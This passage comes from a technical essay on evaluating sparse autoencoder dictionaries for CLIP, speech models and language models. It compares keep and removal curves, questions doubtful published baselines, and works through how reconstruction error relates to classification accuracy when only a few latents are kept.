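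With all latents kept, however, the ReLU and sparsemax dictionaries score 19.8% and 19.5% on aircraft, about 85% of the original accuracy. Reconstruction therefore preserves most of the information CLIP uses to tell aircraft apart, but the 50 listed latents don't contain enough of it. The ranking rule could be responsible, because it counts active patches and so favours latents for sky, runway or fuselage, which don't help distinguish one aircraft from another.

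CLIP's weakness on the task may add to the effect. A model that classifies only 23% of aircraft correctly probably gets many of those right by a narrow margin, so a modest reconstruction error is enough to make those answers wrong. The published accuracies can't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

With one latent kept per class, the sparsemax dictionary reaches 34.8% accuracy on textures, more than three quarters of the original 44.8%. This is the highest share for *n* = 1 among the datasets.

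### Figures that look wrong

Some of the baselines in these tables are hard to believe. Wang and colleagues report CLIP's original accuracy on Caltech101, a collection of images of everyday objects, as 32.4%, while Lim and colleagues report 92.6% for the first half of its classes and 93.5% for the second.

Testing the halves separately makes the task easier because CLIP has fewer wrong names to choose from. An image that CLIP classifies correctly among all the classes would also be classified correctly within its own half, so accuracy on the full set should be somewhat lower than the average of the two halves. The difference is between 1 and 14 points on eight of the ten datasets that the two papers share. On Caltech101 it is about 61 points, far more than the difference in the number of classes could cause.

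Wang and colleagues don't comment on the low figure. A mismatch between labels and class names could produce it, but so could other faults. Whatever the cause, the same ceiling applies to all six dictionaries. Sparsemax reaches 29.3% at *n* = 10 and 31.3% at *n* = 50, which looks like almost complete recovery. If a fault makes roughly two thirds of the images impossible to score correctly, the curve describes only the remaining third.

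The baseline for cars is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues report 32.0%, which is 28 points below the average of the 53.5% and 66.5% that Lim and colleagues report for the two halves. The aircraft baseline of 23.1% fits well with the 21.7% and 28.1% that Lim and colleagues measured, so aircraft are the safer evidence that some tasks need many more latents than others.

The list of datasets doesn't match either. Wang and colleagues name Flowers102 as one of the 11 in their text, but their tables replace it with ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes. Results on Flowers102 would have been useful, since flowers gave Lim and colleagues one of their clearest contrasts between CLIP and MaPLe. The drawings are useful too, because they show that full reconstruction can lose much more accuracy on drawings than on photographs. With all latents kept, accuracy falls from 47.9% to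 31.0% with the ReLU dictionary and to 42.3% with sparsemax. The text also lists PatchSAE and a plain ReLU SAE as separate baselines, but the tables have a single ReLU row.

To interpret the curves, we also need the average number of active latents per token. A list of 50 latents could include everything active on a typical BatchTopK token but leave out most of those active in a ReLU dictionary, which may have many more. One supplementary table has a column headed L0, but its values are between 0.81 and 0.98 and higher is better, so it can't be this average. If it were the share of latents inactive on each token, a TopK dictionary with *k* = 32 would score 0.9993, but its entry is 0.966. We can't use the 149 active latents per token that Lim and colleagues measured either, because they used a sparsity penalty of 0.00008, while Wang and colleagues report 0.001 for their ReLU dictionaries.

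All six dictionaries may also be undertrained. Wang and colleagues report training on 2,621,440 patches, which is about 13,300 images at 197 tokens each, or 13 images per ImageNet class. They trained their dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 on a billion tokens. With so little image data for 49,152 latents, one design could outperform another partly because it learns faster.

### Related experiments from 2026

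Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran a similar experiment in *FailSAE*, their work on predicting when CLIP will make a mistake. They used a dictionary the same size as PatchSAE, averaged each latent's strength over all the tokens of an image and kept the strongest latents. They trained a new five-layer network on these to predict whether CLIP's answer was right and, if not, whether the cause was an ordinary error, a corrupted image or a deliberate attack.

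They trained a separate predictor for each number of latents from 50 to 49,152. Accuracy rose up to 300 latents and then levelled off or declined slightly:

| Images | 300 latents | 500 latents | All latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 72.0% | 72.1% |

Ma and colleagues infer that a small subset of latents holds most of the discriminative power. The evidence that 300 is the best value is weak. Their main results, averaged over three runs with the same 300 latents, give 76.3% on CIFAR-100 rather than 76.8%, so differences of half a point are within ordinary variation. These figures also can't extend the keep curves for CLIP, because the masked latents are fed to a newly trained predictor and not back into the model. Ma and colleagues also adjusted the dictionary to help the predictor while the mask was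 in place, so the 300 latents had been trained for that purpose.

SoftSAE (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), another design that adapts the number of active latents, has no keep curve. It uses a small trained network to predict how many latents each input needs, assigning few to a bird against a plain background and many to a crowded scene or an image containing text. On CLIP's image vectors, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues measured reconstruction and the number of active latents, but not classification accuracy with some of the latents removed. With a target of 100 latents, SoftSAE used 104 on average and explained 90.6% of the variance, against 90.4% for TopK with exactly 100 and 91.2% for BatchTopK with 108. SoftSAE thus reconstructs about as well as the older designs, but these figures don't show whether it would match sparsemax's accuracy when only five or ten latents are kept.

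## Does a steep curve mean that the task information sits in a few latents?

Wang and colleagues' sparsemax dictionary classified 59.9% of ImageNet images correctly with 50 latents kept per class, which is 92% of its full-dictionary accuracy. The conclusion that the class information sits in those 50 latents combines three claims, and a keep curve tests only one of them.

The keep curve tests whether the 50 latents are sufficient, and a removal curve would test whether they are necessary. Testing the last claim, that the remaining latents contain no information about the task, requires deleting the top latents and training a new classifier on the rest.

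A latent can be sufficient for the right answer without being necessary. In the cat picture with four latents, the ear was both, because the network's output was "cat" with the ear alone and "dog" without it. We can add a fifth latent, whiskers, with strength 3, that counts towards the cat score exactly as the ear does. The ear alone still gives the right answer. But without the ear, the whiskers and the fur bring the cat score to 3.8, against 3 for dog, so the answer is still "cat" and the ear is no longer necessary. The whiskers are also sufficient but not necessary, and the answer changes only if we delete both the ear and the whiskers.

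A latent can also be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a network identifies an airliner from the shape of its wing and the number of its engines, with one latent for each. Neither latent alone is enough to identify the airliner, and removing either one causes an error.

*MinShap* (2026), a framework for finding redundant features, expresses this through what a latent adds to a set. If $f_S(x)$ is the network's output on input *x* when only the latents in *S* are kept, the average contribution of latent *j* is

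$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_{S\cup\{j\}}(X) - f_S(X)\big]$$

If *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each step of a keep curve measures this contribution for the next latent in the ranking. Where the curve is flat, the next latents add nothing to those already kept. They may still hold plenty of information, as the whiskers do even when they add nothing to the ear. *MinShap* assumes that a latent which adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to any larger set containing that small set, but allows for exceptions where latents interact. The airliner is such an exception, because the engine latent adds nothing until the wing latent is present.

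### Ten latents to keep, two thousand to delete

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) measured both curves on four speech tasks. They trained BatchTopK dictionaries on HuBERT and Whisper, two models that turn a recording into 50 activations per second. Each dictionary has 6,144 latents, of which about 50 are active at a time. Two of the tasks, classifying the speaker's gender and whether the recording is clean or noisy, have two classes each. The other two, classifying accent and emotion, have five each.

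They ranked the latents by Fisher score, which is high when a latent's strength differs a lot between classes and little within them. Each task had one ranking for all its recordings. They either kept only the top latents or deleted them, decoded those that remained, and trained a new logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the partial reconstructions.

For the two-class tasks, about 10 to 150 latents (at most 2.4% of the dictionary) captured most of the information. The five-class tasks took 500 to 3,000. Yet Aparin and colleagues had to delete about 2,000 latents to remove the information completely, a single figure they give for all the tasks.

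Redundancy can produce both results at once. Imagine 2,000 latents that all say the same thing about a speaker's gender, each of them unreliably. Every latent's average strength is one standard deviation higher for one gender than for the other, and the noise in each latent is independent of the rest. If both genders are equally common, the best classifier that sees *n* of these latents has an accuracy of

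$$A(n) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Deleting *n* latents leaves 2,000 − *n*, so the same formula gives the removal curve.

| *n* | Accuracy with only *n* latents kept | Accuracy with *n* latents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 100% |
| 1,980 | 100% | 98.7% |
| 1,990 | 100% | 94.3% |
| 1,999 | 100% | 69.1% |

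The keep curve is almost at its maximum after 20 latents, even though the information is spread evenly over 2,000. Any 20 of them would give the same accuracy. A keep curve can therefore be steep even when the task information is spread over many latents.

In the real dictionaries for the final layers, fewer than 5% of the latents had a near-duplicate, meaning another latent active on mostly the same moments of sound, so the redundancy doesn't come from copies. It more likely arises because gender affects nearly every voiced sound, so latents for two different vowels in a deep voice both indicate the speaker's gender. This would also explain how 2,000 latents can matter when only about 50 are active at a time, since different latents are active for different speakers and sounds.

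Accents seem to be spread out in another way. Aparin and colleagues point out that an accent depends on several cues, including individual sounds, rhythm and intonation. If each cue supplies something that the others lack, the keep curve has to rise slowly. Reading the two curves together separates these cases better than either curve can alone:

| Keep curve | Removal curve | Likely explanation |
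|---|---|---|
| Rises early | Falls early | A few latents hold most of the information |
| Rises early | Falls late | Many latents repeat the same information |
| Rises late | Falls early | The task needs many latents together |
| Rises late | Falls late | The ranking put unhelpful latents first |

The gap between the curves was widest in an experiment with recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet. One or two latents were enough to tell one vowel from the others, but Aparin and colleagues had to delete 1,152 latents, or 19% of the dictionary, to make "A" almost unrecognisable. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of the dictionary was gone, so the latents near the top of the list were at least somewhat specific to "A".

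One or two of HuBERT's raw coordinates were also enough to recognise a vowel, so the steep keep curve in this experiment is not evidence that the dictionary isolated the vowels better than the original activations did.

### What a new classifier changes

HuBERT has no output for gender or accent, so Aparin and colleagues needed new classifiers. High accuracy therefore shows only that the information is present, as in Makhzani and Frey's experiments. A new classifier can also change the shape of both curves.

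Suppose the 2,000 imaginary latents again have an average strength of 2 for one gender and 3 for the other, and the network decides the gender by checking whether their total strength is above 5,000. If we keep ten latents, the total is about 20 or 30, so the network gives the same answer every time and is right half the time. A new classifier learns a threshold of 25 and is right 94.3% of the time.

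We see the same contrast when we remove latents. After we delete about 370, the total falls below 5,000 for nearly every speaker and the frozen network fails, but a new classifier needs only a handful of the remaining latents. We would therefore conclude from the frozen network that the task needs most of the latents, and from the new classifier that it needs hardly any. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. CLIP is less fragile than this simple adder, partly because cosine similarity ignores the length of the image vector.

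The number of latents that must be deleted to erase a vowel depends on the new classifier and the amount of data as well as on the dictionary. The vowel experiment used logistic regression without the usual penalty on large weights (regularisation), and hiding a vowel took the deletion of more than 1,000 latents. With the standard penalty, deleting 160 to 400 was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the larger number because a penalised classifier may overlook information that is still there. But they acknowledge that their unpenalised classifiers were numerically unstable, since there were more latents than training examples.

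To find out whether a model uses certain latents, an experimenter has to change them and observe the model's output. Aparin and colleagues did this for Whisper, which sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. They trained a classifier to predict these mistakes from the latents. On a collection of music and noise, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.33 with one latent, 0.55 with ten, 0.67 with 100, 0.74 with 1,000 and 0.72 with all of them. They then shifted the strengths of the 100 most predictive latents in the direction that should prevent the mistake. False detections fell from 37% to 11% of recordings, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

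This is good evidence that the 100 latents can influence Whisper's decision, but it doesn't establish that they are the only ones that do. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) notes that pushing a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, because the concept disappears completely only if the experimenter has found every latent that carries it.

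### One to five latents for text, 300 for CLIP's mistakes

One of the eight tests for language-model dictionaries in *SAEBench*, sparse probing, measures the far left of a keep curve. The test covers 35 two-class tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography, the language of a document or the sentiment of a product review. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues average every latent's strength over the first 128 tokens of each text. They pick the one, two or five latents whose averages differ most between the two classes, and train a logistic regression on those averages using 4,000 examples. The test doesn't use the decoder, so the quality of the reconstruction doesn't affect the result.

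Every dictionary they tested did significantly better than the same number of the model's raw coordinates, which scored 65% in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The differences between dictionaries were small and noisy. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, give figures for the same layer on a larger set of 113 tasks. For three of the best designs, a single latent chosen from 524,288 gave between 77% and 79% accuracy.

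For many everyday concepts, one latent carries much of the information, but usually not all of it. A probe that uses whole activations can be much more accurate. In another language model, Pythia-1B, such a probe scored 94% on the *SAEBench* tasks. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the advantage of dictionaries over principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, grew substantially between one latent and five. They suggest that dictionaries may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents.

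A high probing score doesn't show whether other latents hold the same concept, so the benchmark also includes removal tests. In one, the experimenter trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The experimenter then deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much accuracy recovers on a balanced set of biographies. If a few latents hold all the gender information, deleting them should make the classifier rely on profession. The test deletes between 5 and 500 latents, and the main results use 20 because a person could inspect that many by hand.

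Ma and colleagues made the strongest claim about concentration, based on their finding that accuracy at predicting CLIP's mistakes peaked near 300 latents. They didn't delete the 300 strongest latents and train a predictor on the rest, so their results support sufficiency but don't test the claim about the other latents. The slight decline beyond 300 doesn't show that the extra latents carry no information either. Adding inputs can't remove information, so the decline must come from how the predictor learned, or from chance. Each of the predictor's two training stages used only 5% of the available data, which makes it harder to learn to ignore thousands of weak inputs.

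### How much can one latent say?

Low accuracy with a single latent might seem unavoidable, since one number can hardly describe a photograph. But knowing which latent is active is itself information. Picking out one of *m* equally likely items conveys log₂ *m* bits, so naming one latent in a dictionary of 49,152 can convey up to

$$\log_2 49{,}152 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}$$

and identifying one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only

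$$\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10.0 \text{ bits}$$

A dictionary could have one latent for each class and still have 48,152 left over. One active latent would then be enough to classify each image. Real latents convey less than 15.6 bits because some are active far more often than others, but nothing in principle keeps accuracy low at *n* = 1.

How much of this capacity a test can use depends on the way the experimenter picks the latents. If each image keeps its own strongest latent, the choice varies with the image and can reveal what is in it. With a single list for the whole dataset, the choice is the same for every image and reveals nothing, so the network has to rely on the latents' strengths. Suppose it could tell only whether each of the *n* latents was active in an image. There would be 2ⁿ possible patterns, and so at most 2ⁿ different answers. With 1,000 equally common classes, this gives

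$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{2^n}{1{,}000}$$

which is 0.2% for one latent and 3.2% for five. Perfect accuracy would take at least ten. Differences in strength, and in which patches a latent is active on, can raise these limits.

With a class-level mask, the experimenter uses the image's label to choose which latents to keep. If every class had its own top latent, this choice alone could carry the full 10 bits into the network. But in Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, keeping one latent per class gave only 10.9% accuracy even with the sparsemax dictionary. Shared latents probably account for much of the shortfall. If 50 breeds of dog share the same top latent, CLIP receives nearly the same input for all of them and can identify only a few correctly. BatchTopK reached 1.6%, equivalent to recognising every image in 16 of the 1,000 classes and none in the rest.

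The bit count also shows that the extra classes can't account for how much the number of latents rose in the speech results. A two-class task needs 1 bit and a five-class task about 2.3, but the number of latents rose from 10–150 to 500–3,000. The difference must lie in how the latents represent accents and emotions.

### When the same *n* means different things

A wider dictionary has more latents to choose from, so the same *n* allows a more specific choice. There are about 2¹⁰⁴ ways to pick ten latents out of 6,144 and about 2¹³⁴ ways to pick ten out of 49,152.

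Wider dictionaries also tend to split broad latents into narrow ones. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for dogs, and a large one has a separate latent for each of a hundred breeds. If the same latents are kept for every example in the dataset, telling dogs from other animals takes one latent from the small dictionary and about a hundred from the large one. The large dictionary needs only one latent to recognise beagles, but the small one may fail however many are kept. Width can therefore help or hurt accuracy at a fixed *n*, depending on whether the task's classes are broad or narrow.

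In the post that launched the benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) offered a simpler reason why small dictionaries did better at removing a concept with a fixed number of deletions. Ten or twenty latents are a larger share of a small dictionary. They later checked this by varying the number of deletions from 5 to 500. Larger dictionaries still did worse for most designs, so the share deleted can't be the whole explanation. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting is partly responsible.

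Width matters much less in sparse probing. When Vafaii and colleagues increased the number of latents 32-fold, from 16,384 to 524,288, accuracy with one latent rose from 77.1% to 78.9% for their own design and by about 0.6 points for two standard designs. Their design computes the latents' strengths by repeated updates instead of a single pass through an encoder.

The experiments also differ in who shares a list and in what reads the latents afterwards:

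| Task | One list of latents for | What reads the kept latents | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender, background noise | The whole task | A new linear classifier | 10–150 |
| 35 text tasks | Each task | A new linear classifier | 1, 2 or 5 |
| CLIP's mistakes | Each image | A new five-layer network | 300 |
| ImageNet classes | Each class | The rest of CLIP | 1–50 |

Ten latents for the speaker's gender are ten in total, but ten latents per ImageNet class can be as many as 10,000 across the task, so these figures don't show that information about gender is more spread out than information about a thousand kinds of object.

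### Reducing a curve to one number

Two summaries are useful for comparing dictionaries that researchers have tested in the same way. One is the smallest *n* that reaches 90% of the full-dictionary accuracy. If *A*(*n*) is the accuracy with *n* latents kept and *m* is the size of the dictionary, it is

$$n_{90} = \min\{\,n : A(n) \ge 0.9\,A(m)\,\}$$

The other is the area under the keep curve, divided by the width of the range so that it becomes an average accuracy:

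$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \int_{n_{\min}}^{n_{\max}} A(n)\,dn$$

We can also compute the area with log *n* on the horizontal axis, which gives the step from 1 latent to 5 the same weight as the step from 10 to 50. The table gives these summaries for Wang and colleagues' ImageNet accuracies at *n* = 1, 5, 10 and 50, computed with straight lines between the measured points.

| Dictionary | $n_{90}$ | Average accuracy, *n* = 1 to 50 | The same with log *n* |
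|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above 50 | 26.0% | 19.0% |
| BatchTopK | about 45 | 38.1% | 25.1% |
| Sparsemax | about 47 | 47.3% | 36.8% |

BatchTopK does slightly better than sparsemax on $n_{90}$, although sparsemax is more accurate at every *n* that Wang and colleagues measured. BatchTopK's target is easier to reach because its full-dictionary accuracy is lower, at 61.1% against 65.1%. Setting the target at 90% of the original accuracy would remove this advantage, but some dictionaries would never reach that target.

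Chance accuracy also distorts $n_{90}$ on tasks with few classes. If a two-class task has a full-dictionary accuracy of 95%, the target is 85.5%, and guessing already gives 50%. A better target is chance plus 90% of the improvement over chance, which is 90.5% in this case. $n_{90}$ also doesn't reflect any dip in the curve after it reaches the target.

The area uses the whole curve and ranks sparsemax first, but it depends on the range and scale of the horizontal axis. If we extended a linear axis to all 49,152 latents, the first 50 would take up a thousandth of it. Nearly all of the area would then come from between 50 latents and the full set, where Wang and colleagues measured nothing. Two curves that cross can also have the same area, even though one dictionary is better with five latents and the other with fifty. Neither summary of a keep curve measures necessity. For the two-class speech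 tasks, it is more informative to report both that 10 to 150 latents capture the information and that erasing it takes about 2,000.

### Are the top latents specific to their task?

A latent can be both sufficient and necessary for a task because it matters for almost everything the network does. One way to check is to delete the latents chosen for one task and see whether accuracy on other tasks also falls. For text, *SAEBench* deletes the latents chosen for one class and compares the loss of accuracy for that class with the average loss for the others. Dictionaries with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the usual 20 to 200, scored best. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with few active latents has to pack several concepts into each latent, which would make its latents less specific. If so, a design could do well with very few latents partly because it merges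 concepts that ought to be separate.

Li and Subramani (2026) studied specificity across whole tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They spliced a dictionary into each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, 425,984 latents in all, and kept the error terms so that the model's outputs stayed the same. The six tasks include adding two-digit numbers, copying a colour from a passage and answering science questions. For every prompt, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the right answer and selected the top 10% of the latents that received a score. A task's list contains the latents selected for at least half of its 1,000 prompts, and the lists average 226 latents.

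They define the specificity gap as the accuracy a task loses when they delete its own list, minus the average loss when they delete the lists of the other five tasks. For latents, the average gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy. Single neurons had a similar average gap, 29.7%, although their lists were ten times as long. Attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are larger components, had no gap.

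Deleting a task's own list of latents removed all of the accuracy on addition, and between 55% and 72% of the accuracy on the colour task and the two sets of science questions. Deleting the other tasks' lists removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Much of that loss may be general damage rather than overlap between the lists, because the results for addition imply that deleting an equally long list of random latents removed between 25% and 43%. These lists therefore seem to be fairly specific.

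The result was very different on a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and has to supply the other name. Li and Subramani deleted all 256 latents on this task's list, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead deleted the latents selected for each individual prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the latents shared by most prompts represent the sentence's template, while the latents that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

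The comparison isn't quite even, because the selection for a single prompt contained between about 1,000 and 3,000 latents, several times as many as the shared list. Even so, the result shows a weakness in any list built by counting how often a latent matters across many inputs. Such a list favours what the inputs have in common. A class-level mask for beagles could likewise fill up with latents for fur and grass and leave out the latents that identify the breed in a particular photograph.

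## Does a dictionary that reconstructs better also score better with few latents?

A dictionary that reconstructs better often doesn't score better with few latents. Wang and colleagues published FVU figures for four of their six dictionaries. Of these, the ReLU dictionary has the lowest FVU but also the lowest ImageNet accuracy with 50 latents kept per class. BatchTopK has the highest FVU, yet its accuracy is within two points of the best. Reconstruction error counts everything missing from an activation, but only what is missing along certain directions affects a classifier's answer. The difference is easiest to work out when the rest of the network is a linear readout.

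### What a dropped latent does to the error and to the margin

Suppose the score of each class *c* is the inner product of the activation *x* with a fixed vector $w_c$. CLIP's last step works like this, because the length of the image vector doesn't affect which class scores highest. Class *a* beats class *b* when the margin between them is positive:

$$m = (w_a - w_b)\cdot x = g \cdot x$$

Suppose also that the dictionary's directions $v_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the full dictionary reconstructs *x* exactly. If we drop a set *D* of latents, the error *e* and the change in the margin are

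$$\lVert e\rVert^2 = \sum_{i\in D} z_i^2 \qquad\qquad \Delta m = -\sum_{i\in D} z_i\,(g\cdot v_i)$$

Each dropped latent adds its squared strength to the error, but it changes the margin by its strength times $g \cdot v_i$, its alignment with the readout. The alignment can be zero or negative. In the picture of the cat on the lawn, *g* is the difference between the cat score and the dog score:

| Latent | Strength | Alignment with *g* | Error if dropped | Contribution to the margin |
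|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fur | 4 | −0.3 | 16 | −1.2 |
| Ear | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Collar | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| All four | | | 126 | 0.8 |

Dropping the grass makes the reconstruction very poor but doesn't change the margin. The answer does change if the ear is dropped, even though this adds only about a tenth as much error.

The error does limit how far the margin can move. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

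$$|\Delta m| \le \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert$$

so class *b* can't overtake class *a* as long as $\lVert e\rVert < m/\lVert g\rVert$. The right-hand side is the distance from the activation to the boundary between the two classes. For the cat picture it is about 0.55, so the answer is certain to stay "cat" only if the reconstruction is missing less than 0.24% of the squared length. A near-perfect reconstruction therefore protects the answer, but it has to be very close to perfect.

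FVU is also an average over inputs, which weakens the guarantee. Let *V* be the variance of the activations, and suppose every activation lies at least a distance *r* from the nearest class boundary. Markov's inequality then says that the share of answers that change is at most

$$\frac{\text{FVU}\times V}{r^2}$$

If *r*² is 1% of *V*, an FVU of 0.0001 guarantees that at most 1% of the answers change. Wang and colleagues' ReLU dictionary has an FVU of 0.098, which is too high to guarantee any limit on how many answers change.

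Most errors move the margins much less than the bound allows. An error in a random direction in 768 dimensions typically moves a given margin by about 1/28 of the maximum. Some large errors don't change the order of the class scores. For example, if $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and every strength shrinks by 30%, the reconstruction error is 9% of the squared length, but the order stays the same because all the class scores shrink by the same factor.

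These formulas are only approximate for PatchSAE, because one more transformer layer follows the dictionary and that layer isn't linear. The approximation is best for small errors, but keeping only ten latents usually doesn't produce a small error.

### What changes when directions overlap

With overlapping directions, the formula for the margin and the bound still hold, but the formula for the error doesn't. The error becomes

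$$\lVert e\rVert^2 = \sum_{i\in D}\sum_{j\in D} z_i z_j\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

so the cost of dropping one latent depends on which others we drop.

Keeping an extra latent can make a reconstruction much worse. For example, two latents of strength 10 that point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98, almost cancel. Their sum has a squared length of only 100 + 100 − 196 = 4, so dropping both adds 4 to the squared error, while dropping just one adds 100.

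Latents that point in similar directions cause a milder problem. Suppose two latents have strengths 3 and 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Dropping the weaker one adds 4 to the squared error. Raising the other's strength from 3 to 4.6 would reduce this to 1.44, but the test doesn't adjust the strengths. A dictionary that divides one direction among several latents therefore loses more than necessary when we keep only a few.

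### Error and accuracy with all latents kept

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results for dictionaries trained on CLIP's final image vectors, where a linear readout is exactly the right model. The researchers trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and measured how often it gave the same answer for the reconstruction as for the original vector.

| Dictionary | FVU | Cosine similarity to the original | Same answer |
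|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weak sparsity penalty | 0.004 | 0.998 | 99.4% |
| TopK, *k* = 256 | 0.011 | 0.994 | 98.7% |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 64 | 0.162 | 0.917 | 93.1% |
| TopK, *k* = 64 | 0.172 | 0.912 | 93.0% |
| ReLU, strong sparsity penalty | 0.185 | 0.928 | 97.7% |

When the FVU is about 0.01 or less, the reconstructions preserve nearly every answer. Among the three poor reconstructions, the one with the largest error preserves the most answers. Errors in the reconstructions' length probably explain part of this. If we rescaled each reconstruction to the best length, the remaining error, as a share of the original vector's squared length, would be one minus the square of the cosine similarity between the two vectors. That is about 0.14 for the heavily penalised ReLU dictionary, 0.16 for BatchTopK and 0.17 for TopK. The sparsity penalty shrinks the latents' strengths, which raises the ReLU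 dictionary's FVU without harming classification much.

Lim and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty while they were choosing settings for PatchSAE. They did this with a larger CLIP model and dictionaries trained only on the class token, and they measured CLIP's own training loss:

| Penalty weight | Active latents | Squared error | Loss, original → reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,571 | 0.0000 | 1.927 → 1.926 |
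| 0.00008 | 29.5 | 0.0026 | 1.859 → 1.702 |
| 0.0008 | 5.6 | 0.0069 | 1.856 → 1.693 |

Without a penalty, both the reconstruction and the loss are essentially perfect. Between the other two dictionaries, the reconstruction error grows more than two and a half times, but the loss hardly changes. This loss is an insensitive measure, since it also did not reflect the 3.4-point fall in PatchSAE's accuracy, but the pattern fits the derivation.

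Reconstruction error predicts a language model's loss best when little else varies. Gao and colleagues kept L0 fixed, changed only the size of the dictionary, and found a clean power law between squared error and the damage to the model's predictions. But at the same L0 and squared error, TopK dictionaries did less damage than the other designs. The relation also broke down in some cases, such as when they changed *k* after training, and a keep curve involves that kind of change.

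### The ReLU dictionary reconstructs best and scores worst

For the four dictionaries with published FVU figures, Wang and colleagues report:

| Dictionary | FVU | ImageNet accuracy, *n* = 50 | ImageNet accuracy, all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.098 | 34.9% | 63.7% |
| Sparsemax | 0.129 | 59.9% | 65.1% |
| TopK | 0.169 | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| BatchTopK | 0.278 | 58.5% | 61.1% |

The contrast between ReLU and BatchTopK extends beyond ImageNet. With all latents kept, ReLU is more accurate on 10 of the 11 datasets, as its lower FVU would suggest. But with only 50 latents kept, BatchTopK is more accurate on all 11.

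FVU doesn't always predict full-dictionary accuracy either. TopK has a much lower FVU than BatchTopK, but with all latents kept it is less accurate on every dataset except the satellite photographs. CKNNA, which measures how closely inputs' nearest neighbours in the latents match those in the original activations, does better here. It ranks TopK last and BatchTopK third, as full-dictionary accuracy on ImageNet does, though with only four dictionaries this agreement may be luck.

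The FVU column may not describe the same reconstructions as the accuracy columns. Wang and colleagues don't name the model, dataset or dictionary size for their FVU figures. GPT-2 is unlikely, because the sparsemax dictionary has the lowest error at every size in their GPT-2 results, while in this table the ReLU dictionary does. CLIP seems more likely, partly because the table has the same five measures, under the same headings, as the main results in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, where L0 means the share of latents that are inactive.

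That convention could account for one of the odd L0 values. The earlier study removed the TopK limit after training and kept every latent with a positive value, so a dictionary trained with *k* = 64 had 5% of its latents active, which is at least 200. If Wang and colleagues did the same, their TopK dictionary could have about 1,700 active latents instead of 32. But its FVU would then measure a different reconstruction from the one they used to classify images. The convention also doesn't explain the entry for sparsemax, which has no limit to remove. An inactive share of 0.979 would mean about 1,000 active latents out of 49,152, but Wang and colleagues report an average of 24.

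These figures therefore suggest a mismatch between FVU and few-latent accuracy, and the derivation gives good reason to expect one, but the figures can't show how large it is.

### Fifty latents out of 149, or out of 32

The derivation also shows why the FVU of a full dictionary is the wrong error to compare with accuracy at small *n*. If the directions are perpendicular and the error term is perpendicular to all of them, the error of a partial reconstruction has two parts:

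$$\lVert x - \hat{x}_S\rVert^2 = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\notin S} z_i^2$$

FVU measures the first part. At small *n* the second is usually much larger, and it depends on how many latents share the work.

Imagine a ReLU dictionary with an FVU of 0.10 and 149 equally strong latents active on every token, and a TopK dictionary with an FVU of 0.17 and 32 equally strong ones. We keep the *n* strongest latents on each token:

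| | ReLU, 149 active | TopK, 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, *n* = 10 | 6% | 26% |
| Variance explained, *n* = 50 | 30% | 83% |
| Variance explained, all latents | 90% | 83% |

The ReLU dictionary does better than the TopK dictionary when all latents are kept but far worse when only the strongest are kept, even though nothing is wrong with its latents. In practice, latents differ in strength, so the gap would be smaller. A class-level mask can also miss some of the TopK latents.

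The figure of 149 active latents comes from PatchSAE, but Wang and colleagues used a penalty weight 12.5 times as large. In Lim and colleagues' trials, a tenfold increase in the weight cut the number of active latents by a factor of 5.3. A similar cut would reduce 149 to about 28, and the ReLU and TopK dictionaries would then have nearly the same number of active latents. However, the two weights may not be comparable, because a penalty weight's effect depends on how the code scales the squared error, for instance whether it sums or averages over the 768 coordinates. If the published L0 is instead read as the share of inactive latents, the number of active latents would be about 3,500.

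The accuracies suggest that the ReLU dictionary has a large L0. Adding the remaining latents to the first 50 per class raises ImageNet accuracy by 28.8 points for the ReLU dictionary but only 2.6 points for BatchTopK. The ReLU dictionary therefore keeps much of its useful information outside those 50 latents. It may have many more active latents, or counting active patches may be a poor way to select among them.

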